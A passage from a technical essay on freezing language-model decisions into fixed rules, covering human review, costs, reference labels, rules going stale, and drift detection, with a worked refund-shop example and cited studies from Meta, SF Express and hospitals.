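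At Meta, a bug in how the system treated hidden fields made some rules fail to match cases they should have covered, so those cases went to the model instead. Nothing visibly broke, since the model gave a valid answer each time, but coverage seemed to stop growing even though engineers kept adding rules. Fixing the bug raised coverage at once. A team can look for this fault by running each new rule on the cases that led to it and checking that the rule, not the model, decides them.

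#### When the system stops for a person

Meta sends a decision to human review if any of these conditions holds:

- The model's confidence is too low, after engineers have compared its scores with how often it is actually right.
- Three judgments by a larger model produce no clear majority or agree poorly overall.
- The case may belong to a rare, sensitive category where a miss would be costly.
- The label changes when the system removes a single weak piece of evidence.
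- A proposed rule could reduce protection for a sensitive class.
- The program that controls automatic improvement has detected a problem.

The three judgments use different prompts. One asks the model to classify the asset directly, another to criticise the evidence first, and the third to ignore names and descriptions. All three judgments come from the same model, so they can agree on the same mistake. Removing pieces of evidence is a better test for some of those mistakes because it doesn't depend on the judgments disagreeing. If a shop's model switched from approving a refund for a phone charger to rejecting it when an engineer deleted the customer's postcode, the shop would have good reason not to freeze that judgment, however often the model repeated it.

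The program that controls automatic improvement has five states, which Meta calls observing, maintaining, conserving, pausing and diagnosing. It moves from normal work to conserving when gains slow and to pausing when quality is in doubt. If a fundamental fault keeps recurring, it moves to diagnosing and stays there until a person intervenes. It also ends runs that alternate between two prompts without improving, which has saved thousands of model calls per stalled run. Stopping automatic improvement prevents further changes to prompts and rules, but the rules already in use still determine decisions.

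Meta reports that a separate team compared this approach with three alternatives and chose it for its own work. That is some evidence for the approach, but the team is also part of Meta, and Meta published no error rates for the rules.

### What the remaining model calls cost

With Meta's cost ratio of roughly 400 to 1, the total saving depends on how many requests still reach the model. If a rule decision costs 1 unit and the fallback handles a share *f* of requests, the average cost per request is

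> (1 − f) × 1 + f × 400 = 1 + 399f

| Share sent to the model | Average cost per request | Compared with using only the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 100% |
| 15% | 60.9 | 15.2% |
| 10% | 40.9 | 10.2% |
| 5% | 21.0 | 5.2% |
| 1% | 5.0 | 1.2% |

At Meta's fallback share of about 15%, the model accounts for almost 99% of the computation, so making the rules faster would save almost nothing. A bug like Meta's that sent another 10% of requests to the model would raise the average computation per request from 60.9 to 100.8 units, an increase of about two-thirds.

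The abstract of Meta's talk at @Scale, an engineering conference, describes the aim as driving model use "toward near-zero". The table gives a reason to be cautious about that aim. Freezing the first 85% of requests achieved about 85% of the possible savings. Freezing the rest could save at most another 15%, and those are the new and ambiguous requests, where a rule is most likely to be wrong.

The savings on model calls also have to be weighed against the cost of wrong decisions. Suppose a model call costs the refund shop one cent and the average small refund is $25. The rule for 6,000 requests then saves $60 a day, but it also approves the 60 requests that the model would have rejected. If the model was right about just three of them, the rule loses $75 a day in bad refunds, more than it saves. That is one more reason to have a clerk review those 60 before the rule goes live.

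### Keeping reference labels apart

The clerk's answers are useful partly because they don't come from the model. Suppose the shop's model was 92% accurate in September, and engineers are now choosing between two new prompts. One leaves the model's answers unchanged, while the other corrects five of the eight mistakes in every hundred requests and adds no new ones.

| Prompt | Agreement with the model's September answers | Accuracy on reference labels |
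|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 100% | 92% |
| Corrects five mistakes per hundred | 95% | 97% |

If the engineers scored the prompts against the September answers, every correction would count as an error, and they would choose the useless prompt. This helps explain why Meta's optimisation run was misleading, since its score could rise if the classifier merely became better at reproducing its own answers.

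Meta therefore keeps two processes separate. One is for trying out prompts and rules, and it can change quickly. The other is for building the set of reference labels, which a model's answer enters only after a person has reviewed it. If a label later changes, Meta keeps the old one on file with its source.

People at Meta review uncertain and high-risk cases. This uses their time well, but it can miss errors the model makes consistently, because those don't look uncertain. Meta partly addresses this by adding rare sensitive data, borderline cases and harmless data that looks sensitive to the reference set. Reviewers still need a random sample of ordinary cases to find mistakes that nobody thought to look for. Ideally, they would judge those cases before seeing the model's answer, unlike the auditors at SF Express, who saw the system's recommendation first.

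SF Express has plenty of labels because its auditors review every case as part of their normal work. After at least five similar errors, the system proposes a change to one or two rules. Zha and colleagues designed it to accept the change only if the revised rules still give the right result on every past case that the old rules got right.

This standard is stricter than requiring better average accuracy, and it sometimes blocks a good change. For example, a condition that stopped 80 wrong refunds but also blocked one correct refund would fail. SF Express can't have kept to this standard for every earlier case, because the live rules' accuracy on the main benchmark fell from a peak of 81.1% to 79.6%. According to Zha and colleagues, the later rules did better on newer cases.

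The team also had a false alarm, an apparent drop from 81.1% to 77.3% that came from comparing scores on different sets of cases. The drop disappeared when they ran every version on the same set.

### Rules that start from a human correction

Two systems for programmers turn a person's corrections of the model into lasting rules, and each has its own test for which ones to keep. These rules mostly guide or check a language model instead of replacing it, so they aren't frozen rules in the full sense.

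*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a person meant a correction to last and how far it applies. If a programmer tells a coding agent to add no outside software "for this refactor only", the instruction ends with the task. The same instruction about "this project" becomes a rule for the project, even if the programmer gives it only once. When the meaning or scope remains unclear, the system creates no active rule.

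Zhou and colleagues tested this step on 192 instructions. It correctly turned down all 48 that applied to only one task and set aside all 24 that didn't make clear when they applied. Of the 120 that should have become lasting rules, it accepted 113. Two judges agreed that the rule kept the instruction's original meaning in only 105 of the 120.

The rules changed later behavior. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna broke at least one preference in 34.7% of test questions with the rules, compared with 73.6% with the best competing memory system. Claude Haiku 4.5 still did so in 68.8% of questions with the rules. The corrections came from simulated users, and real users may be less clear about what they want.

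The other test is whether the model needs the rule at all, regardless of the person's intention. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka et al., 2026) studies Kleene, a code-review system at the Japanese company GA technologies. Kleene collects comments that human reviewers made on past code and screens out those with little general value. For each remaining comment, it shows a model the same code without the comment and gives the model up to three chances to make the same point. If the model never does, Kleene drafts a rule from the comment.

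Of 974 comments tested, the model failed to raise 627 in any of three attempts. It raised the other 347 at least once, so those didn't seem to need a rule. But requiring only one success in three attempts is a generous standard. If the model would notice a problem 30% of the time, it has a 66% chance of noticing it at least once in three independent attempts. Kleene would then usually drop the comment, even though the model would miss the problem in most later reviews.

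The tests can give opposite answers. Suppose a manager at the refund shop tells the model that the shop never accepts returns after 30 days. TellOnce would keep this rule because the manager means it to last, but Kleene would drop it if the model already rejects late requests. Kleene's test is suited to adding knowledge that the model lacks. A shop that wants to replace model calls with rules would instead want to freeze the judgments that the model already gets right every time.

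Neither test shows that a rule will be useful later. Asada and colleagues followed 464 of Kleene's rules that had at least one chance to apply during a 65-day period. The reviewing model cited 259 of them as a reason for a comment, and 94 led to a comment with a recorded change to the code. Nobody knows why the model never cited the other 205, because the system didn't record which rules the model had read or whether the problem came up. The study also had no comparison group without the reproduction test, so it can't show whether the test improved the rules.

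Counting citations was a poor way to judge a rule. In a close reading of 12 rules, 45 of the 79 additional comments that cited them asked for no change. The rules had also moved away from what the human reviewers wrote. Of the 56 clauses that the model cited as reasons, only two appeared explicitly in the original comments. Another 38 added conditions to something a reviewer had written, and the researchers found no source for the other 16.

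TellOnce and Kleene both test new rules on examples. Before activating an automatic check, TellOnce generates three to nine examples, including at least one to which the rule doesn't apply. Kleene tests only whether the model comments when it should. Both kinds of example would be easy to write for the refund shop, where a rule against refunds on gift cards should block a refund on a $25 gift card but not on a $25 scarf.

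### When people can game the rule

A rule can pass every test and then fail because people learn how it works. Stripe's *Refund abuse* describes people who search a shop's policy for weaknesses, such as automatic approval below a certain amount, then exploit them repeatedly through several accounts. The refund rule, with its $40 limit, is an obvious target. It was tested on requests from customers who didn't know about the limit, so the results are weak evidence of how it will handle customers who do.

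*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) measured this effect with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones, and a formula was used to predict facts about them from those records, such as whether they had a high income. The researchers offered participants money if they could get the formula to place them in a certain group, and told some of them how it worked. Disclosure lowered the performance of ordinary formulas by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for formulas that accounted for how hard each behavior is to fake.

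Keeping the rule secret is the usual defense. The Daily Dot's *Walmart and Amazon are changing their return policies* reports that the two companies don't heavily publicise their policies on refunds without a return, to avoid fraud. Fortune (2024) reported that retailers grant such refunds somewhat sporadically, typically for cheap items. That unpredictability may help protect retailers, and a fixed rule would remove it.

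But secrecy can backfire. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) proves this for a simplified setting in which people change their details to win approval and the decision-maker keeps revising the rule in response to mistakes. People who know the rule change their details only when it helps, while those who have to guess from past rules may also do so when it doesn't. This makes it harder for the decision-maker to work out people's true details and, in the worst case, multiplies the number of mistakes.

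The Kenyan results suggest that secrecy still helps while it lasts, and a worst-case proof doesn't contradict that. But a frozen rule may not stay secret for long. In the model by Shao and colleagues, people estimate the current rule by averaging past ones, so if the rule never changes, their estimate matches it.

A better defense is to use conditions that are hard to fake. In Kenya, people found it easier to change how many texts they sent than how many they received, and easier to change the average length of their calls than how much the length varied. A refund shop could require an account with two years of paid orders, which costs a fraudster far more than opening a new account. It could also cap automatic refunds at three per customer a month, which limits the monthly loss from each account to $120. Keeping the language model wouldn't remove the problem, because customers can also learn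 which typed reasons get approval.

### Rare cases with a high cost

The shop gets perhaps a few requests a year like the one from the customer whose phone charger caught fire. It can't test a rule for such cases on past decisions, because even a thousand ordinary requests may not include one. A single mistake could also leave a dangerous product on sale. This is why Meta sends cases that may belong to rare, sensitive categories to a person even when the model is fairly confident.

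Rarity is a weaker reason not to freeze a judgment when experts have already agreed on what to do, because the rule can come from their written standard instead of thousands of examples. In the clinical-guideline study *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, running the guideline as code had its largest advantage for patients whose cancer had spread. The code chose the reference scenario for 86.8% of them, compared with 52.1% for the best language-model set-up. For high-stakes decisions like these, relying on the model would be riskier, though the code's 13% error rate would still call for a doctor's review.

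A shop without such a standard can freeze the decision to ask for help. For example, it can send every request that mentions fire or injury to a clerk, much like mushi's rule for human messages. This would catch some harmless complaints about a "fire-red" scarf, but each would take only a minute of the clerk's time.

### When the standard is in dispute

Suppose the shop's written policy doesn't mention opened cosmetics, and half of the clerks refund them while the other half refuse. The model approves these refunds 98% of the time, which is consistent enough to freeze. But the reference label depends on which clerk reviewed the case, so labels can't settle whether the rule is accurate, and freezing it would make the model's usual answer company policy.

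If the model decides such cases until people agree, it is already applying a policy, and fairly consistently. When it approves 98% of the requests, the question has in effect been answered. Keeping the model mainly makes that answer harder to see, and a customer in the other 2% has no rule to appeal to.

A manager could instead choose a temporary policy, write it as a rule and set a date to review it. Clerks who disagree would then have a specific rule to argue against. Meta similarly treats disagreement between judges as a possible sign that the policy needs clearer guidance or the classifier needs narrower categories. If the manager can't decide yet, the shop should send opened cosmetics to a clerk and record the reasons for each decision. Those reasons would give the manager a better basis for choosing a policy than the model's usual answer.

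## How a frozen rule goes stale

Whether a rule is stale depends on what it is supposed to match. Suppose the refund shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14 on November 1. On November 5, a customer asks for a refund on a $25 scarf bought 20 days earlier, and the rule approves it. The approval conflicts with the new policy but matches the model, which also approves the request because nobody has updated its prompt. The approval is also correct, because the customer's October receipt promises 30 days.

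By December, the October receipts have all expired. The rule is now wrong about every request that arrives between day 15 and day 30, but it still matches the model perfectly.

A team should therefore choose a standard when it promotes a rule, along with a minimum level of agreement. Let *r(X)* be the rule's answer to a case and *Sₜ(X)* the answer that the standard gives at time *t*. The rule's agreement with the standard is

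> Aₜ = Pₜ( r(X) = Sₜ(X) )

where Pₜ is the share of the cases that the rule decides at that time. If the shop sets the minimum at 98%, the rule goes stale when some change pushes Aₜ from above 98% to below it. With correct answers as the standard, Aₜ is the rule's accuracy. With the teacher's answers, it is the rule's fidelity. A rule can also go stale by becoming unnecessary, even if Aₜ never falls.

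### Changes in the cases, the answers and the teacher

Write *Y* for the correct answer to a case and *T* for the teacher's answer. Three things can change over time: the mix of incoming cases, P(X); the correct answer to a given case, P(Y|X); and the teacher's answer to a given case, P(T|X). The rule always gives the same answer to the same case, so

> accuracy at time t = Σ Pₜ(x) · Pₜ(Y = r(x) | x)
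>
> fidelity at time t = Σ Pₜ(x) · Pₜ(T = r(x) | x)

where the sums run over all the cases that the rule covers. A change in the mix of cases can move both measures. A change in the correct answers moves only accuracy, and a change in the teacher moves only fidelity. A shop that tracks only fidelity can therefore miss a change in its own return policy.

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses the standard names for two of these changes, *virtual drift* for a change in P(X) and *real drift* for a change in P(Y|X). Neither term covers a change in the teacher.

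#### A sale changes the mix of cases

After a sale on coats and electronics, the shop gets 15,000 refund requests a day, and 6,000 of them are small and recent enough for the rule. Coverage falls from 60% to 40%. The model now handles 9,000 requests a day instead of 4,000, so the bill for model calls more than doubles, although every decision by the rule may still be right.

The sale may also bring more requests between $30 and $40, where the rule is right less often. This would lower the rule's average accuracy, just as the rise in electronics requests lowered its fidelity. If accuracy drops from 99% to 97.7%, the rule is stale under a 98% standard, even though no request's correct answer has changed. Accuracy will probably recover when the sale returns stop coming in, so the shop could hand back the $30 to $40 requests for a few weeks without changing the rule's text.

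#### A new product changes the answers

Now suppose the 30-day window stays, but the shop starts selling Halloween costumes, which customers can return only within 14 days. The shop gets 300 costume return requests a day, and the rule approves them all, including 150 that arrive too late. If the rule made 60 mistakes in 6,000 daily decisions before, it now makes 210 in 6,300, and its accuracy drops from 99% to 96.7%.

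Which kind of drift this is depends on the fields you look at. In the full order record, costumes are a new kind of case, and the correct answers for scarves and chargers are the same as before. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls the arrival of a previously unseen region of inputs *expansionary virtual drift*. But the rule uses only the amount and the number of days. For those two fields,

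> P(Y | amount, days) = Σ P(product | amount, days) · P(Y | amount, days, product)

where the sum runs over product types. The costumes change the first factor, and that is enough to change the result. A $25 request on day 20 used to deserve approval almost every time, and now it sometimes doesn't. Measured on the rule's own fields, this is real drift.

The right fix is to add a condition on product type. An engineer who looked only at amounts and days might instead shorten the refund window to 14 days for everything, and the shop would then deny refunds it owes on scarves.

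A policy change can alter the correct answers even when no new kinds of cases appear. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. When the policy changed, so did the correct label for 10,000 of them. A frozen rule that had reproduced every old label would have dropped from 100% accuracy to 80%. This was one policy change on one subject, so the size of the drop can't be generalized to other policy changes.

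Lu and colleagues also allow for a change in the set of possible labels. If the refund shop added store credit as a third outcome, its rule could never produce that outcome, no matter how the engineers tuned the $40 limit.

Inputs and answers often change together. EuroSCORE is a fixed formula for a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how it performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011:

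| | Average predicted risk | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% |

A fixed formula's average prediction can rise only if its inputs change, so the patients' recorded risk must have increased. Deaths fell anyway, which suggests that patients with the same recorded risk had become more likely to survive. The formula already overestimated deaths by more than a third in 2001, and by 2011 it predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred.

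#### An update changes the teacher

Suppose the provider updates the shop's model, and the new version is stricter about the reasons customers type. The old version approved requests that gave "changed my mind" as the reason, but the new one rejects them. These requests make up 5% of the rule's cases, so the rule's fidelity falls from 99% to about 94%.

The rule's accuracy stays the same, because the shop's policy lets customers change their minds. The model needs fixing. If the engineers revised the rule to match the model, they would add 300 wrong refusals a day.

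Changes like this may be fairly common, and providers don't always announce them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 hosted model services from ten providers over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services. All but three involved open-weight models, which customers might have expected to stay the same.

A shop that can still run both versions of its model can measure the change directly. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, defines the drift between two versions as the share of requests on which their outcomes differ:

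> D = P( gₜ(X) ≠ gₜ₊₁(X) )

where gₜ(X) is the old version's outcome and gₜ₊₁(X) the new one's. A value above zero is not a failure in itself, since the new outcomes may be better. Its use is to pick out the requests that somebody should read. Some of the differences will also be noise, because a model doesn't always agree with itself.

### When a condition changes its meaning

A rule reads fields that other software fills in from the customer's request. Its decision on a request *x* is therefore *r(φₜ(x))*, where φₜ is the software that turns requests into fields at time *t*. If φₜ changes, the rule can fail even if the customers, the policy and the teacher stay the same.

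Suppose the shop opens a British site and the amount field starts holding pounds for some orders. The condition "under 40" now lets through a £39 jacket, which costs about $50. If instead the payment team starts storing amounts in cents, a $25 refund becomes 2500, and the rule covers almost no refunds.

A renamed field can do more damage. If "purchase date" becomes "order date", the rule finds nothing under the old name. Well-written code would then send the request to the fallback, but code that doesn't check for missing values might treat the blank as zero days since purchase and approve a refund on something bought three years ago.

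Hospitals have long used fixed rules of this kind. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, which kept checking for code 40.

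This had no effect for the first year, because patients already on the drug kept the old code and new patients weren't due for an alert yet. After that, the number of alerts slowly fell as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013 one of the researchers happened to use the alert in a demonstration, and it didn't appear. The hospital fixed it the next day. By then the alert had fired 23,519 times since the change, about 9,774 fewer than the expected 33,293.

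At the same hospital, an outside service that sorted drugs into classes broke after a server restart and stopped classifying any drug as an antiplatelet, the class that includes aspirin. An alert recommending antiplatelets then appeared for heart patients who were already taking them. It fired 94,343 times in 19 days, when about 24,751 would have been normal. Doctors complained almost at once, but nobody had complained about the missing thyroid alerts, which is probably why that fault lasted more than three years.

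Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, 18 of whom had seen malfunctions after a change in codes or fields. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey doesn't show how common these malfunctions are across hospitals, but it suggests the Boston case wasn't unusual.

### Rules that were wrong from the start

A rule that starts producing errors may have been wrong all along rather than gone stale. The refund shop's policy has always excluded downloaded software, so if the rule approves refunds for software, it was already wrong when it was promoted. If it approves late costume returns, it went stale when the shop began selling costumes.

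A rule that has gone stale and a rule that was wrong from the start can cause the same drop in accuracy. At SF Express, one early rule rejected an appeal if the case showed a certain code for shared liability. Two test rounds after Zha and colleagues added the rule, accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. The rule had rested on a misunderstanding from the start, though the drop looked like drift. The screen showed the current liability code, which an auditor might have assigned minutes earlier while granting the appeal. Each round had only 10 to 20 cases, so the earlier rounds could easily have missed the problem.

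The same company later had to add five rules to its live set within a week to handle patterns that had appeared in recent cases. Zha and colleagues call these "drift-response rules". These and other edits raised accuracy on that week's cases from 75.1% to 76.8%, partly because the team had looked at those cases when writing them. On cases from before the live period, accuracy rose only from 77.0% to 77.3%. The gain would be larger on recent cases if the patterns were mostly new, but fitting the rules to those cases would produce a similar difference.

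A team can usually tell whether a rule went stale or was always wrong by running it on cases from before its promotion, with freshly reviewed labels. If the rule fails on those cases too, it was always wrong, and the team has to recheck every decision made with it and find out why it passed the tests. If the rule went stale, the team only has to recheck decisions made since the change that made it stale.

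An accidental edit can also break a rule. Another Brigham alert, which reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead, stopped working for 850 days after someone added two conditions to it, apparently by mistake. Nothing relevant in the world had changed, and locked, versioned releases like Meta's would have prevented the failure.

### Whether a better teacher makes a rule stale

Suppose a much better model comes out and nothing else changes. The refund rule is exactly as accurate as it was the day before.

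On one view, a rule is not stale just because a later model would write a different one. Simpson and colleagues treat their legal rules this way. Each set of rules carries a record of the model version that wrote it, and it stays unchanged until somebody deliberately rewrites it and runs the tests again. A regulator who has approved a set of rules can then rely on it, even when a provider silently changes the model.

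The case for calling the rule stale is that the reason for promoting it no longer holds, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. Suppose the rule and the old model were both 99% accurate on the 6,000 small requests. The rule then saved $60 a day in model calls without reducing accuracy. If the new model is 99.5% accurate, keeping the rule means 30 extra mistakes a day. If those are wrongly approved refunds of $25 each, the shop loses $750 a day to save $60.

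For a business decision like this one, the second view seems right, because promoting a rule always means comparing it with the fallback. But if a rule correctly states a law or written policy, a better model cannot improve on it.

Even for the refund rule, the new model has to be better on the rule's cases, and a higher version number is poor evidence of that. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals by the same standard. If a funder had accepted the top 30%, switching to the new version would have replaced 37% of the accepted proposals for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Part of that change is run-to-run noise. However, the new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals one identical score, even though it wrote specific comments on each. On code reviews, the same version could still tell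 good work from bad.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found similarly mixed results in essay marking. All five model updates it tested changed how severe the marks were. Updating Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 brought the marks closer to those of human raters, but updating 4.5 to 4.6 took them further away. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) also found no consistent evidence that newer versions are better at judging whether a search result is relevant.

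A model can also improve overall but get worse on the cases the rule covers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term *negative flip* for a case the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old model was right on 920 of 1,000 refund requests. The new one corrects 50 mistakes but introduces 20 negative flips, so it is right on 950. If most of the 20 are small refunds and most of the 50 are large ones, the shop should keep the old rule and use the new model as its fallback.

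### Rules that outlive their purpose

A rule can keep giving correct answers after it is no longer needed. If the refund shop stopped selling anything under $40, its rule would never be wrong again, but engineers would still have to read it, test it and work around it.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, looked for such rules in a personal repository that three AI agent tools edited every day. It held text files and scripts for job applications, language study and household administration. The rules govern a model rather than replace one, so they aren't frozen rules in the sense used for the refund shop. Some are written instructions that the agent reads, such as one to check the newest log entry first. Others are automatic checks, such as a script that blocks a change from being saved if a count in a document is out of date.

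The study covers six weeks, from September 4 to October 15, 2026. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 agent failures, of which 48 were stale documentation, meaning statements that had been true until another file changed. The next largest group, wrong facts stated by an agent, had 20. The total of 48 makes stale documentation look more dominant than it was, because 35 came from two audits on a single day. Without that day, the count is 13 out of 83.

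Stale statements kept appearing in new forms. A check added on September 24 covered files that have to change together. Then outdated counts appeared, and new checks on October 3 dealt with those. References to scripts that no longer existed came next. Each check stopped the pattern it was written for, but a different pattern appeared within one to nine days.

Meanwhile, the written rules grew from a total of 4,921 words to 15,122 in 41 days, even though Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cut them by about a third during that time. A size limit on the main rule file mostly moved the growth into other files. The system did not remove old rules automatically.

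#### How much an audit finds

Once a month, a language model audits the repository for stale statements. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested the audit by planting 20 errors in a snapshot that already had 47 known stale statements, then running the audit three times with each of three models.

| Model | Known stale statements found | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |
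| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |

These are averages per run. The three Sonnet runs together found 64% of the known statements, and 12 of the 47 did not turn up in any of the nine runs. At least 93% of the findings in every run were correct. Even the 50% may overstate how much the audits can find, because 22 of the 47 statements came from an earlier audit by a language model.

The planted errors were much easier to find, so a team that tests its audit only on planted errors will overestimate how many errors it catches. The audits did best where two files contradicted each other. They caught every mismatched schedule, but only a third of the wrong deadlines and wrong descriptions of what a script does.

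#### Replaying old failures

In the last part of the study, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested whether old fixes still make a difference by choosing five past failures and restoring the repository to the moment before each fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then did each original task three times without the fix and three times with it. The table shows how often the failure occurred.

| Past failure | Fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
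|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts in documents | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later one reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using an em dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Erasing unsaved notes | Automatic block | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task takes | Written rule | Declined | Declined |

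The outdated counts were the only mistake that returned. The model avoided the mistakes in the next three rows by itself, but only the reversed decision is a fair test of whether the rule is still needed. The other two are not fair tests because a written ban on em dashes was in force in both conditions, and the model never tried the command that would have erased the notes.

The model declined the last task because of another rule, under which agents should put off inessential work when a deadline is near. The restored repository was from the past, but the computer's clock showed the current date, so old deadlines looked urgent. The rule's text was fine, but the setting had changed what its condition meant, much as the new drug code did in Boston.

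Tests on older models gave some evidence that the fixes had once mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 put an em dash in one of three letters written without the check. Claude Sonnet 5 used an em dash with the check on, and the check caught it. The written rule about time estimates made no difference to Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it.

All of this comes from one repository, run by the person who wrote the rules and chose the tests, with three runs per condition. The clearest result, three failures in three runs against none in two, could still arise by chance about one time in ten. The original failures happened with other models, so their absence here doesn't prove that an upgrade fixed them. Three clean runs are also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%. This evidence is too weak to justify removing an easily maintained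 block on a command that destroys work.

### Recording the model version and a re-test date

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi proposes labeling every rule with the model version that made it necessary and a retest date. When the model changes, the team would replay the task behind each rule with that rule switched off, and archive written rules that no longer affect the result. The 30 replays on Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so cost is no obstacle for a small system.

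The idea also applies to frozen rules, but the test for retiring them is different. A written instruction is probably unnecessary if the model behaves well without it, but when a model gives the same answers as the refund rule, the rule is working and saving 6,000 model calls a day. A frozen rule becomes unnecessary when its cases stop coming, or when the fallback is cheap and accurate enough that the rule's savings no longer cover its upkeep.

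A frozen rule also depends on more than a model version. The refund rule's record might read:

> The standard for this rule is 98% accuracy on reference labels. The rule is based on the August version of the teacher and version 7 of the return policy. Amounts are in US dollars, without shipping. The rule needs re-testing by March 1, or when any of these changes.

Most of this record helps with changes that somebody knows about. When management issues version 8 of the return policy, an engineer can search for every rule that depends on version 7. The date is for changes that nobody connects with the rule. It can't replace regular monitoring, because the March date could be months away and the late costume returns alone would cost the shop about $3,750 a day.

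A re-test also has to use current cases. The Boston alert would have passed any test on patients who started amiodarone before November 2009, since their records still had the old code. A yearly test with a newly created patient record would have exposed the fault by November 2010, about when the first alerts failed to appear.

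## Detecting change without new labels

Judging a decision a second time requires a model call or a clerk's time, so it helps to know how much a team can learn from the records it already has. The refund shop has every request, its fields and the rule's answer, but it doesn't know which answers were right.

### What the shop can count

Coverage is the cheapest thing to watch. It would reveal both the sale and a switch from dollars to cents, the latter within minutes.

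An organization with many rules can also count how often each one fires. At the Boston hospital, comparing each week's count with the previous week's would have caught the sudden jump in antiplatelet alerts, but probably not the slow decline in thyroid alerts. Catching a slow decline requires comparing counts with those from a fixed period, such as the last month in which somebody checked that the alert worked.

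The mix of outputs can help detect change when a rule gives several answers. The refund rule only approves, so its outputs add nothing to what coverage already shows.

A team should monitor the input fields a rule doesn't use as well as the ones it does. The refund rule can't distinguish late costume returns from other requests, but the product field would show this new type of request on the first day it arrived.

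The relationship between two fields can also change while each field's own distribution stays the same. Suppose a rule covers requests that are both recent and for cheap items. In both March and April, half of all requests are recent and half are for cheap items. If all the requests for cheap items are recent in March but none are in April, the rule's coverage drops from 50% to zero.

### A test on refund amounts

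Counts vary by chance, so the shop needs a way to tell when a change is real. For a single numerical field, such as the amount, the usual choice is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. It compares the share of requests below each possible amount in an old sample and a new one. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares.

Suppose the shop draws 200 requests from before the sale and 200 from after it:

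| Amount | Before the sale | After the sale | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $20 | 40% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Under $30 | 60% | 30% | 0.30 |
| Under $40 | 75% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Under $80 | 88% | 70% | 0.18 |
| Under $150 | 95% | 86% | 0.09 |

If the largest gap is the one at $30, the statistic is 0.30. For samples of *n* and *m* requests, the limit for a 5% false-alarm rate is about

> 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

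which is 0.136 here. The gap is more than twice that. If nothing had changed, a gap this large would arise about three times in 100 million tests.

A shop that tests 20 independent fields at 5% each has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), an early comparison of shift detectors on image data, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. They were surprised that testing one dimension at a time with this strict correction worked about as well as testing all dimensions jointly.

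With large samples, the KS test has the opposite problem and flags differences too small to matter. If we compare all 10,000 requests from one day with 15,000 from another, the limit falls to 0.018, so a difference of two percentage points triggers an alarm. Most pairs of days differ by at least that much. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

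Banks and lenders often use a measure of size instead, the population stability index (PSI). It sorts amounts into bins and adds up

> (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

over the bins. For the six bins that the table implies, the PSI is 0.42. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.2 as drift, and Solozobov uses 0.25 for credit data. Unlike the KS limit, these thresholds don't tighten as the sample grows, but they are conventions, and nothing ties them to the number of wrong decisions.

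### Tests on a rule's answers

For answers that fall into categories, the matching tool is the chi-squared test. Suppose a set of rules sends support tickets to three teams, normally 50% to billing, 30% to delivery and 20% to technical support. Out of 50 new tickets, the shop would expect 25, 15 and 10. It observes 15, 15 and 20. The statistic adds up (observed − expected)² / expected:

> 100/25 + 0/15 + 100/10 = 14

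With three categories, the 5% limit is 5.99, and a value of 14 would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

Fixed rules are at some disadvantage here, because a rule that outputs only "billing" or "delivery" has no probabilities to test. In a comparison by Rabanser and colleagues, the best detector ran KS tests on a classifier's predicted probabilities. With 100 new images, it detected 47% of the simulated shifts, while a chi-squared test on the classifier's final answers detected 22%. With 10,000 images, the figures were 79% and 57%.

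#### From the rule's answers to the correct ones

A change in a rule's answers can sometimes show how the correct answers have changed. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) consider a pneumonia classifier that flags 0.1% of X-rays for months and then 5% one week in January. They ask what the true rate of pneumonia is.

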